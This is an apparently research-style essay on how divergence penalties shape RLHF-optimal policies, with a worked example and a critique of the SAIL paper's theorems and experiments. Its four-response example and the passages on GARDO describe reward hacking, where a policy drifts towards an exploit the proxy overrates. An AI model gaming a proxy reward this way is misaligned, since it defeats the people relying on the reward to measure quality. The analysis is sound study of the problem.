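Chi-squared needs the cut-off at zero because its marginal cost, 2κt, vanishes as t goes to zero. Nothing resists the removal of a response's last bit of probability. Under either KL penalty that resistance grows without limit, so every response the reference policy can produce keeps some probability. *EMA Policy Gradient* lists the chi-squared formula without the cut-off, together with a condition on λ that makes it valid. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives the general version. As long as the penalty is strong enough that no response reaches zero, the formula simplifies to

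$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r_{\text{ref}}}{2\kappa}\right),$$

and the average reward rises from the reference policy's average, r̄_ref, by the variance of its rewards divided by 2κ. Papers differ by a factor of two here. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, put a ½ in front of the divergence, so their coefficient is twice κ.

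### Four responses, one of them an exploit

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A is a harmless non-answer, B and C are good answers, and D is an exploit that the proxy scores highest but people would rate lowest. The reference policy gives D once in a thousand samples.

Coefficients for different penalties are not comparable, so a fair comparison sets each one to reach the same average proxy reward. Here the target is 1.0, up from 0.301 under the reference policy. With rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is exactly 1 when A and D have equal probability, which makes the coefficients easy to find:

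- Reverse KL needs 0.700 = 0.001·exp(2/β), so β = 2/ln 700 = 0.305.
- Forward KL needs 0.700/λ = 0.001/(λ − 2), so λ = 2.0029 and γ = λ − 1 = 1.003.
- Chi-squared needs 0.700·(0 − λ) = 0.001·(2 − λ), so λ = −0.0029 and 2κ = 0.301 + 0.0029, which makes κ 0.152.
- An entropy bonus needs 1 = exp(2/τ), which no finite τ satisfies. Only the limit of an infinitely strong bonus, the uniform policy, has an average as low as 1.0.

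| | A | B | C | D | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | | |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | | |
| Reference policy | 70.0% | 25.0% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Forward KL, γ = 1.003 | 35.05% | 25.0% | 4.9% | 35.05% | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| Entropy, τ → ∞ | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.305 | 7.5% | 71.0% | 13.9% | 7.5% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
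| Chi-squared, κ = 0.152 | 0.7% | 82.5% | 16.2% | 0.7% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

(Rounding the coefficients to γ = 1 and β = 0.3 changes little: D's share is still 35% under forward KL and becomes 8% under reverse KL.)

These four policies get the same proxy score, but their true rewards range from slightly worse than useless to nearly perfect. Forward KL does worst because it heavily penalizes making a common response rare but barely penalizes making a rare response common. As a result, A keeps half of its original probability, while D's probability can grow by a factor of 350. To reach the target average with that much of A left, the policy has to produce a lot of D.

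*EMA Policy Gradient* explains this another way. A forward KL penalty has the same optimum as a reverse KL penalty used with a transformed reward, −γ ln(λ − r) plus a constant, which exaggerates differences among the highest rewards. In the example, the difference between rewards 0 and 1 becomes 0.69, and the difference between 1 and 2 becomes 5.88.

Chi-squared does best because its marginal penalty grows in proportion to t. D grows by a factor of 6.6, compared with 75 under reverse KL, and nearly all the gain in proxy reward comes from B and C, which were common enough to grow without incurring much penalty.

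The penalties also differ in how quickly D's share grows as they are weakened. Under forward KL, D reaches a 50% share when γ falls to 0.77, a cut of less than a quarter. Under reverse KL, it reaches 50% when β falls to 0.175, a little over half the original value. Under chi-squared, κ has to fall by a factor of about 150, to 0.001. With an entropy bonus, D already has half the probability at τ = 1.13, and it has 93% at τ = 0.3. A team that tunes reverse KL by watching the proxy could therefore go from a tolerable model to one that mostly cheats by cutting β by no more than half.

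This ranking depends on the exploit being rare under the reference policy. None of the penalties uses information about true reward. If D were an excellent answer that the reference policy rarely gives, chi-squared would suppress it just as much. If the reference policy gave the exploit as often as it gives B, all three penalties that use the reference would let the trained policy give it often. Whether real exploits are rare enough for a reference-based penalty to help is an empirical question, which the section on reward hacking discusses.

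### What happens to equally good responses

B and C have the same reward, yet the reference policy gives B five times as often (0.250 against 0.049). The ratio is the same in every row of the table except the one for entropy, where it is 1:1. This is not a coincidence. In the condition r − βf′(t) = λ, the factor t depends on the response only through its reward, so a penalty towards a fixed reference policy multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same number, at any coefficient. (If the chi-squared cut-off applies, it removes both.)

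For reverse KL, dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1)}{\pi_\beta(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two conclusions from this ratio. When rewards are equal, as they are for all correct answers in RLVR, lowering β does not make the correct answers that the reference policy rarely gives more likely relative to the others. When rewards differ even slightly, a small β strongly favours the higher-scoring response. At β = 0.001, a response that scores 0.01 higher than an alternative equally likely under the reference policy becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use the same ratio to explain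 reward hacking in image generators. If the proxy reward ranks a worse image above a better one, the exponential raises the worse image's probability relative to the better one's in the same way.

When correct answers earn equal rewards, the exact optimum keeps the reference policy's diversity among them, so "designed to mode collapse" is slightly too strong for this case. In a version of the example without D, as β goes to zero, B's share tends to 84% and C's to 16%, the same 5:1 ratio as before. So if a model trained on pass-or-fail rewards ends up with much less variety among its correct answers than the reference model had, either the rewards were not equal or training did not reach the optimum.

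*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty leaves every response with positive probability and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The premise is right, but a positive probability can still be negligible. At β = 0.001, a response that scores 1 less than another has its relative probability multiplied by e^(−1000), so nobody will ever sample it.

As γ shrinks, forward KL lowers the probability of weaker responses more slowly, in proportion to γ instead of exponentially. That probability never reaches zero, but it is very small when γ is small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the formula to whole strategies, meaning groups of responses that solve a problem in the same way. If the best strategy beats every other by at least Δ in reward, and the reference policy uses it with probability p, then all the other strategies together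 keep a probability of at most γ(1 − p)/Δ. With p = 0.2, Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.001, that is 0.8%.

### Bounding the bias

The formulas need the reward of every response, which nobody has for a real model. A bound on the regularisation bias needs much less. Let π* be any policy to compare with, such as the one with the highest reward. Since π_β maximises reward minus penalty, it does at least as well as π* on that objective:

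$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Moving the terms around, and dropping one that can only help, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] \;\le\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This proof doesn't use the closed form, so it also holds for the best network of a given architecture, provided the architecture can represent π*.

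In the four-response example, the policy with the highest proxy reward always gives D. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln 1000 = 6.91, so the bound on the loss at β = 0.305 is 2.11, while the actual loss is 2 − 1 = 1. The bound adds no information here, because π_β never earns less than the reference policy's 0.30, which limits the loss to 1.70. The bound is more useful for a less extreme comparison, the reference policy restricted to B and C. That policy earns 1 and has a divergence of ln(1/0.299) = 1.21, so the bound guarantees that π_β earns at least 0.63.

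With pass-or-fail rewards, the natural π* is the reference policy restricted to responses that pass. If the reference policy passes with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p), and the bound becomes β ln(1/p). The exact pass rate is also available in this case:

$$\text{pass rate of } \pi_\beta = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

At p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 0.46, but the true loss is 0.0045. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that this is typical for entropy. The error shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, while earlier estimates had it shrinking only in proportion to τ. The exponent depends on the problem, and in a single-step problem it is set by the gap between the best reward and the next best. Most of this benefit is therefore lost when a graded reward has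 many near-ties.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the simple bound still shows roughly where the penalty begins to overwhelm the reward. At β = 1/ln(1/p), the bound reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so it no longer limits the loss. At that value p·e^(1/β) equals 1, and the exact pass rate is about one half. For a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts, this happens at β = 0.072.

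The same proof works for chi-squared, where the bound is κ(1/p − 1). Huang and colleagues' guarantee includes a similar term, along with others for errors in the reward model. The proof fails for forward KL because a π* that never gives some response has an infinite divergence, but the closed form still gives a bound. The total probability of the passing responses can't exceed 1, so λ must be at least the reward for passing plus γp. Since λ is also the average reward plus γ, the loss is at most γ(1 − p).

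| Penalty | Largest possible loss of reward | Empty at p = 0.1 if | Empty at p = 0.000001 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | γ(1 − p) | γ ≥ 1.1 | γ ≥ 1 |
| Reverse KL | β ln(1/p) | β ≥ 0.43 | β ≥ 0.072 |
| Chi-squared | κ(1/p − 1) | κ ≥ 0.11 | κ ≥ 0.000001 |

In the four-response example, the penalties with smaller bias have lower true reward. Bias measures lost proxy reward, so a small bias is harmful when the best policy for the proxy is to cheat. Forward KL does little to hold back a rare response, whether it is an exploit or the only correct solution, while chi-squared holds back both. From a starting pass rate of p = 0.000001, reverse KL with β = 0.05 raises the pass rate to 99.8%, while chi-squared with κ = 0.05 raises it to only 0.0011%.

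When successes are common, the cut-off in chi-squared can make its bias exactly zero at a positive coefficient, an advantage the table does not show. With pass-or-fail rewards, this happens when 2κ is at most p, so at p = 0.1 any κ up to 0.05 gives a policy that always passes.

For a whole dataset, the reverse KL bound is β times the average of ln(1/p) over prompts, so a few prompts that the reference policy almost never solves can account for most of it. If the reference policy cannot produce a passing response to a prompt, the bound is infinite, which is appropriate because π_β will not produce one either.

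### Why the entropy bound is so much larger

An entropy bonus is a reverse KL penalty towards the uniform policy, so the same proof applies. With N possible responses, the divergence of any policy from uniform is at most ln N, so the bias is at most τ ln N. For responses of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, ln N is 1,000 × ln 128,000, or about 11,760. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the bias can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is useful only when τ is below about 0.000085.

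In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) proves a slightly better version, which subtracts τ ln M if M responses are optimal. This reduction is small in practice. If ten different tokens would be acceptable at each of the 1,000 positions, M is 10^1000 and ln M is 2,303, so 9,457τ remains. The result is again τ ln(1/p), where p is now the chance that random tokens form a correct answer. A reference model that solves a problem 1% of the time gives 4.6β instead.

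For both reverse KL and entropy, the bound is pessimistic until the coefficient gets close to the threshold, but ordinary entropy coefficients are far past it. In this example, at τ = 0.001, the reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000, while those odds start at e^(−9457). The regularised optimum is therefore effectively random text, and a proof that training converges to it quickly would be a reason not to use the method.

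The problem appears even with a single token. *TRE* (2026) uses a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. If one next token is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, the optimum at τ = 0.1 picks the good one only 13% of the time, because there are so many others. *TRE* points out that errors then compound, since one wrong step in a chain of reasoning can spoil everything after it.

Real training runs stop long before they reach this optimum, but they can move visibly towards it. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a few meaningful tokens had nearly all the probability for a model's first token before reinforcement learning with a plain entropy bonus. Afterwards, the distribution was almost uniform, with many meaningless tokens near the top. In Shen's controlled test with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when only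 one was.

The bound also depends on whether the code sums entropy over tokens or averages it. The figure of 11,760τ assumes a sum. If the code averages over the 1,000 tokens instead, the penalty is a thousand times weaker at the same τ, and the bound is 11.76τ, which is uninformative only above τ = 0.085. A coefficient that has a negligible effect in code that averages can therefore severely harm the policy when copied into code that sums.

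### Estimating the shift before training

The regularised optimum for a real model can be estimated without training anything. For reverse KL, this involves sampling responses from the reference policy, scoring them, and weighting each one by exp(r/β). The weighted share of responses with some property, such as being correct or using a known exploit, estimates its share under π_β. For the other penalties, λ has to be found first. Grill and colleagues show that for forward KL it lies between the largest value of r + γπ_ref and the highest reward plus γ, and that repeatedly halving this interval finds it. For chi-squared, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* computes λ directly from the sorted sample rewards. It then accepts or rejects fresh samples so that the accepted ones approximately follow the optimum and can be read as examples of the target policy's responses.

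The main weakness of this estimate is that it can miss rare responses. In the four-response example, 100 samples from the reference policy will miss D 90% of the time. The estimate for reverse KL would then be an average proxy reward of about 0.92 with no exploits, when the correct values are 1.00 and 7.5%. The number of samples needed depends on how much the penalty lets a response's probability grow. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows that for chi-squared, the probability can grow by a factor of at most about the range of the reward divided by the coefficient, whereas for reverse KL the factor can be the exponential of that ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.05, the factor is at most about 20 for chi-squared but can be 485 million for reverse KL. The estimate is therefore most reliable for the penalty that changes the probabilities of rare responses least, and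 for reverse KL at small β it mainly shows what happens to responses that are already common.

The weights also have to apply to whole responses. For individual tokens, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces exp(r/β) with exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of continuing optimally after that token, including future KL penalties. Using Q instead of average reward can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose one first token leads to a reward of 0.6 for certain, and another leads to 1 or 0 with equal chance under the reference policy. The second has a lower average reward, 0.5, but at β = 0.1 its value is 0.1 × ln(0.5e^10 + 0.5) = 0.93, because the trained policy will mostly choose the continuations that succeed. If the reference policy gives both tokens equal probability, the regularised optimum picks the second 27 times as often as the first, while weighting each token by its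 average reward would favour the first.

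## A worked case: the KL term added to SAIL

The SAIL paper cited at the start of the background section, which Wu and colleagues presented at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, gives a motive for a penalty, then theorems, then experiments, so readers can check each step. The paper is right about its core idea, that a large enough forward KL penalty makes SAIL's objective strongly concave within a bounded region. But several of the theorems fail or guarantee little as printed, and the penalty coefficients listed for the experiments are probably too small for the proof to apply.

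### What SAIL maximises

In online alignment, the reward model learns from preferences between the policy's responses, and the policy changes whenever the reward model does. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) formulates this circular dependency as a bilevel problem. The outer level fits a reward r to preferences between pairs of responses, and the inner level requires those responses to come from the KL-regularised optimal policy for r. Solving this directly requires second derivatives of the whole model, which are impractical to compute for a large network.

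They avoid this by using the formula for the reverse KL optimum, π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z. Solving it for r gives β times the log-ratio of the policy to the supervised starting model π_SFT, plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the outer problem removes the reward model and leaves one objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma(\beta h_\theta)\big], \qquad h_\theta = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l)}.$$

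Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) maximises the same expression over a fixed dataset, whereas in SAIL both responses come from the current policy.

J measures how well the policy's implied reward predicts preferences between its own responses, not how good those responses are. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so J = −ln 2 ≈ −0.693. A policy that always gives the same response has the same J, because the two responses in each pair are identical and so have equal implied rewards.

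Suppose there are two possible responses, A and B. People prefer A in 90% of comparisons, the starting policy gives A 10% of the time, and β = 0.1. J is highest, at −0.646, when the policy gives A 66% of the time. A reward that matched these preferences would score A higher than B by ln 9, and the KL-regularised optimum for that reward would give B about three times in a billion. The policy that maximises J therefore gives A much less often than the policy RLHF would aim for with an accurate reward model, so a shortfall in J is a poor measure of what users lose.

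The gradient of J has two parts. The first is the DPO gradient, which raises the score of preferred responses in the pairs already sampled. The second accounts for the effect of θ on which pairs the policy generates. Ding and colleagues describe the second part as pushing the policy towards pairs that are as diverse as possible, which they regard as useful exploration. In the example, the second part holds A's probability at 66%, whereas the DPO gradient alone would keep raising it until B almost disappeared.

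Wu and colleagues' theorems assume that each stochastic gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J. Their pseudocode samples pairs and then differentiates the average of ln σ(βh) over them. With the samples held fixed, this gives only the DPO part of the gradient. An implementation that doesn't add the other part follows a different gradient from the one the theorems describe.

### The region where SAIL is said to be strongly concave

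For their log-linear policies, Wu and colleagues write the score of a response as θ·ψ(x, y), where ψ is a fixed vector of features of length at most 1. The normalising constants in h then cancel, which leaves

$$h_\theta = (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot\big(\psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where θ₀ is the starting point. Let C be the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy, averaged over prompts. A second assumption, like the one Gaur and colleagues make at the starting point, is that the smallest eigenvalue of C is at least some μ_F > 0 throughout the region.

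Their first theorem concerns J without the added penalty, in a ball of radius B around θ₀. The proof splits the curvature of J into four terms, bounds each by its worst value in the ball, and arrives at

$$-\nabla^2 J \succeq 4 f(\beta B)\, C, \qquad f(x) = \ln(2 + e^{2x} + e^{-2x}) - e^{2x}.$$

The function f starts at 0.386, falls as x grows and reaches zero at x ≈ 0.174. On this reading, J is strongly concave while β times the distance from the start is below 0.174. Further out, the log-likelihood ln σ(βh) can become so negative that the curvature term it multiplies outweighs the terms that make J concave.

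A quick check shows that something is wrong. As β goes to zero, J becomes −0.693 for every policy, so it has no curvature at all, yet the bound still promises curvature of 1.55C. The mistake is a lost minus sign in the appendix. One of the four terms can lower the curvature by as much as −ln σ(−2βB) times a positive matrix, and the proof adds this amount instead of subtracting it. The appendix also counts a factor of two twice. With both corrected, the same steps give

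$$-\nabla^2 J \succeq -2\left(e^{2\beta B} + 2\beta B\right) C,$$

which is negative for every radius. The argument doesn't establish strong concavity anywhere, even at θ₀.

No better proof could rescue the theorem, because the two-response example is a counterexample. Give A the feature 1 and B the feature 0, let p be the starting probability of A, and let q be the share of comparisons that A wins. The second derivative of J at the start is

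$$J''(\theta_0) = p(1-p)\left[2\beta(1-2p)(2q-1) - \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\right].$$

With p = 0.1, q = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is +0.011, so J bends upwards at the centre of the region where, according to the theorem, it bends downwards. The same is true for any β below 2.56. The figure of 0.174 therefore results from the error and should not be quoted as a property of SAIL.

### What the added term does

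The mistake strengthens the case for changing the objective if one wants a global proof. For one prompt and a log-linear policy, the forward KL that Wu and colleagues multiply by γ and subtract equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta) = \ln\sum_y e^{\theta\cdot\psi(y)} - \theta\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\psi] + \text{constant}.$$

The penalty's gradient is the average feature vector under the trained policy minus the average under the reference policy. Differentiating again gives C, the covariance matrix of the features under the trained policy. A covariance matrix never has a negative eigenvalue, so the convexity shown earlier for two responses holds for any number of them. Subtracting the penalty, weighted by γ, therefore adds downward curvature γC to the objective. Every harmful term in the proof is bounded by a multiple of C, so a large enough γ outweighs them all.

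Apart from a constant, the added term −γ·KL(π_ref‖π_θ) is γ times the average of ln π_θ(y) over responses from the reference policy, so maximising it is supervised fine-tuning on the reference policy's own outputs. If π_ref is the supervised model, as the paper recommends, the policy learns from preferences while also imitating the model it started from. SAIL already keeps the policy close to that model through the log-ratios in h, and the new term adds a second penalty for moving away from it.

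### How large γ has to be

For a feasible ball of radius B (B_θ in the paper), the second theorem says that the regularised objective is strongly concave if

$$\gamma > 4\ln\sigma(2\beta B) + \frac{4\beta\,\sigma(2\beta B)}{\varepsilon} + 4\ln\sigma(-2\beta B).$$

The theorem places no limit on ε, a free constant from the proof. With ε fixed, the last term goes to minus infinity as the region grows, so the threshold falls without bound. It should rise instead, because the penalty has to cancel more harmful curvature the further the policy can move. The missing condition, ε ≤ βσ(−2βB), appears only in the appendix. With it, the lowest threshold is −4f(βB), which rises steeply with the radius.

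That version still contains the sign error. Correcting the error and the doubled factor gives γ > 2(e^(2βB) + 2βB), which is at least 2 for any region. A small change to the proof does much better. The exponential comes from a cross term between two matrices, and the appendix bounds it as if they were unrelated. Both are in fact equal to 2C. Using this gives

$$\gamma > 4\beta\big(B + \sigma(2\beta B)\big),$$

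so γ = 4β(B + 1) is always enough. This threshold goes to zero with β, as it should, since J is flat in that limit.

| βB | Printed threshold, with the appendix's limit on ε | Same proof, corrected | Tighter bound, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.174 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 18.8 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 202 | 117 | 8.4 |

In the two-response example, the unpenalised optimum lies 2.85 from the starting point, so we take B = 3. The tighter bound then requires γ above 1.46, but direct calculation shows that any value above 0.123 is enough for this example.

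| γ | Probability of the preferred response A at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66% |
| 0.001 | 65% |
| 0.01 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.125 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 10.5% |

The starting policy gives A 10% of the time. With the coefficient the general bound requires, the theorem would guarantee fast convergence to a policy that has learned almost nothing. Slack in the proof partly explains this, but even the smallest coefficient that makes this objective concave limits A to 29%. Gradient ascent doesn't need the penalty here, because J rises all the way from the starting policy to its maximum. A non-concave objective can therefore be easy to maximise, although this example has only two responses and a real objective might have points where gradient ascent gets stuck.

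### The bias and the rate

The fifth theorem bounds the distance between the maximiser θ* of J and the maximiser θ*_γ of the regularised objective:

$$\|\theta^*_\gamma - \theta^*\| \le \frac{\gamma\, G}{\mu_\gamma}.$$

G bounds the gradient of the KL term and μ_γ is the strong concavity constant. The loss in J is at most half the smoothness constant of J times the square of this distance, so the bound contains a factor of γ². Wu and colleagues present this bounded loss as the tradeoff for access to the whole feasible set.

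The γ² suggests that the bias vanishes for small γ, but μ_γ depends on γ too. The second theorem gives μ_γ = (γ − T)μ_F, where T is the threshold that γ has to exceed. The distance bound is then

$$\frac{G}{\mu_F}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{\gamma - T}.$$

If T is positive, this quantity grows without limit as γ decreases to T, levels off at G/μ_F as γ increases, and never goes to zero. With the printed thresholds, it can go to zero only when βB is below 0.174, where no penalty is needed according to the first theorem.

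The constant it levels off at is also too large to be useful. If the reference policy is the starting model θ₀, the KL term has zero gradient there and curvature of at least μ_F in every direction. Its gradient at θ* is therefore at least μ_F times the distance from θ₀ to θ*, and G must be at least that large. The bound on the distance from the regularised optimum to θ* then always exceeds the distance from the untrained model to θ*, so the theorem cannot show that training brings the policy any closer to the original optimum.

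The argument from the previous section gives a better bound without assuming curvature or smoothness. It limits the loss in J to γ·KL(π_ref‖π_θ*), which does go to zero with γ. In the two-response example, the bound is 0.68γ and training can add at most 0.047 to J. The bound is therefore informative only for γ below about 0.07, which is too small to make the objective concave.

The fourth theorem gives the fast rate, and it has an avoidable flaw. With step size η, the printed proof multiplies the shortfall in the regularised objective at every step by

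$$\frac{L}{\mu}\left(1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2\right),$$

where L is the smoothness constant, an upper limit on curvature, and μ is the lower limit. The best step size is μ/L². Writing κ for L/μ, the factor is then κ − 1/κ, which is below one only if κ is under 1.62. Otherwise the bound grows with every step. For large γ, a ratio that low would require the features to vary almost equally in all directions, under every policy in the region. With d features of length at most 1, the smallest eigenvalue of C is at most 1/d, so language-model features are very unlikely to come close.

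The flaw arises because the proof converts distance in parameters into a shortfall in the objective at every step, and each conversion loosens the bound by a factor of L/μ. A theorem in the appendix already shows that the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ημ + η²L² per step. Converting only once, at the end, gives linear convergence for any L/μ if the step size is small enough, up to a noise term that larger batches reduce. This standard analysis recovers the form of the result, with the number of samples growing like (1/ε)·ln(1/ε) for a fixed γ.

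Wu and colleagues derive a smoothness constant L of 40 ln(1 + e^(2βB)) + 32β + 2β² + γ, which is more than 27 even for a tiny region. They remark that this is too large for a meaningful global rate and assume a sufficiently small L instead. But the objective determines how small L can be, so a smaller value needs to be proved or measured. Assuming one leaves open whether the theorem applies to SAIL.

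Without any penalty, SAIL has a weaker guarantee. An appendix to the same paper proves that projected stochastic ascent on plain SAIL finds a nearly stationary point with on the order of 1/ε² samples, for any differentiable policy that satisfies the smoothness and gradient assumptions. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) obtain a similar result for log-linear policies in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*. Adding the penalty guarantees global optimality at a better rate, but only for a restricted class of policies and for the regularised objective, which has a different optimum.

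Li and colleagues also add their own penalty, to account for errors in the preference probabilities. They assume that each probability may be wrong by up to ρ, and show that the worst-case SAIL loss equals the ordinary loss plus ρβ times the average size of h. The penalty follows exactly from this assumption, but it does not make the objective concave. In their experiment, which used 12 candidate responses per prompt and a policy with seven features, the penalty cut the average size of h from 0.493 to 0.0025, while the loss under the true preferences rose from 0.6923 to 0.6931.

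That second loss is ln 2, the value for the starting policy, and an average h of 0.0025 means the policy had barely moved. Li and colleagues report that the penalised policy does better once the preferences have shifted about 23% of the way from the true ones to the worst case. Because the penalised policy is almost the starting policy, this is in effect the point where ordinary SAIL training becomes worse than hardly training at all. The coefficient ρβ was only 0.0075, but the absolute value has a kink at zero, so even a small coefficient can hold a policy at its starting point, depending on how it compares with the slope of the objective.

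### The experiments

Wu and colleagues first tested their penalty on four simulated robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo physics engine. They compared it with SAIL without the penalty and with PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning control from preferences. They report Cohen's d, the difference in average reward divided by the variation between random seeds. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

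| Penalised SAIL against | Door Open | Walker Walk | Walker Stand | Cheetah Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Plain SAIL | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

All eight differences favour the penalty. But Cohen's d measures how large a difference is, not how certain it is, and the paper does not give the number of seeds. As a rough guide, distinguishing a true effect of 0.87 from noise takes about 10 seeds per method, and an effect of 0.46 takes about 37.

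The Phi-3 result in the background section comes from the paper's language-model tests, which all use the same kind of GPT-4 comparison. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset tests helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback contains general instructions. The table gives percentages of wins, ties and losses, with losses calculated by subtracting wins and ties from 100.

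| Model and dataset | DPO | SAIL | SAIL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 26 / 14 / 60 | 29 / 0 / 71 | 43 / 6 / 51 |
| Qwen 0.5B, UltraFeedback | 0 / 7 / 93 | 1 / 8 / 91 | 3 / 18 / 79 |
| Phi-3 3.8B, UltraFeedback | 11 / 15 / 74 | 15 / 60 / 25 | 30 / 40 / 30 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, UltraFeedback | 22 / 24 / 54 | 23 / 29 / 48 | 34 / 29 / 37 |

The penalty raised the win rate in all four rows and cut losses in all but the Phi-3 row. The number of prompts is missing. If it was 100, which would fit the whole-number percentages, two win rates near 30% would have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be clearly more than sampling noise. The gains of 14 points for Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF and 15 points for Phi-3 are just above that threshold, while LLaMA-3's gain of 11 points is below it.

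The plain SAIL baseline may also be weak. On the same dataset, with GPT-4 as judge, Ding and colleagues originally reported win rates of 41% to 47% for three versions of SAIL on Phi-3, and 36% to 50% on LLaMA-3. The newer baselines won only 15% and 23%. Some of the gap could come from ties. Counting each tie as half a win raises the newer Phi-3 baseline to 45%, in line with the original results, but raises the LLaMA-3 baseline only to 37.5%, near the bottom of the original range. Counted the same way, penalised SAIL on LLaMA-3 gets 48.5%, about what the best original version achieved without the penalty. The prompts or the judge setup may differ between the papers, so the comparison is a reason to rerun the experiment but doesn't establish that the baseline is weak.

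To get closer to the theory, Wu and colleagues then froze everything except the final linear layer and tried three values of γ on UltraFeedback.

| Model | SAIL | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1 / 6 / 93 | 3 / 6 / 91 | 4 / 10 / 86 | 3 / 14 / 83 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 16 / 44 / 40 | 16 / 44 / 40 | 21 / 36 / 43 | 23 / 34 / 43 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 5 / 26 / 69 | 7 / 26 / 67 | 7 / 35 / 58 | 13 / 28 / 59 |

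In all three models, wins minus losses never gets worse as γ rises, and the highest γ tried gives the best result. This is the paper's best evidence that the KL term has an effect. The individual differences are small, but a consistent trend across models is harder to attribute to chance.

### Whether the theorem explains the results

The last-layer runs use coefficients (γ) of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all below the minimum of 2 required by the corrected version of the printed proof. Even under the uncorrected condition, these coefficients barely enlarge the region of strong concavity. Setting γ = 0.1 extends it from βB < 0.174 to βB < 0.184, and γ = 0.001 changes the bound only in the fourth decimal place.

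The tighter bound could cover γ = 0.1 if β were 0.01 and the policy stayed within a distance of 1.9 of its starting point. At β = 0.1, the value in Li and colleagues' experiment, the bound requires γ above 0.2, however small the region around that point. Wu and colleagues report neither β nor the radius for their language-model runs, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the bound covers those runs.

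The last-layer setting also violates the assumptions in two ways that no choice of γ can fix. First, a language model applies a softmax at each token, and each normalising constant depends on the tokens before it. For responses longer than one token, these constants do not cancel between two responses, so h is not linear in θ. Second, adding the same vector to the output weights of every token leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the objective is flat in those directions. This contradicts the assumption that μ_F is positive. Removing the redundant directions would fix only the second problem. The penalty is still convex in the last layer's weights.

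So the improvement probably doesn't come from the global strong concavity that the theorem describes. The penalty might still help optimisation locally by steadying noisy updates, since Ding and colleagues found that SAIL could become unstable when fresh responses made up more than 30% of the mixture or when the extra gradient term had too much weight. Another explanation is that SAIL training damages an already capable model, and the penalty limits the damage by training the model to imitate the original. Before any preference training, the instruction-tuned Phi-3 and LLaMA-3 won 31% and 34% of Ding and colleagues' comparisons. Penalised SAIL won 30% and 34% in the newer paper, but the two papers score ties differently, so the match is only suggestive.

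The tables would help to separate these explanations if they also included a row for the untrained checkpoint, evaluated by the same judge, and the value of J that each run reached. If the penalty improves optimisation, penalised runs should reach a higher J in the same number of steps. If it mainly preserves the starting model, they should reach a lower J but still win more comparisons.

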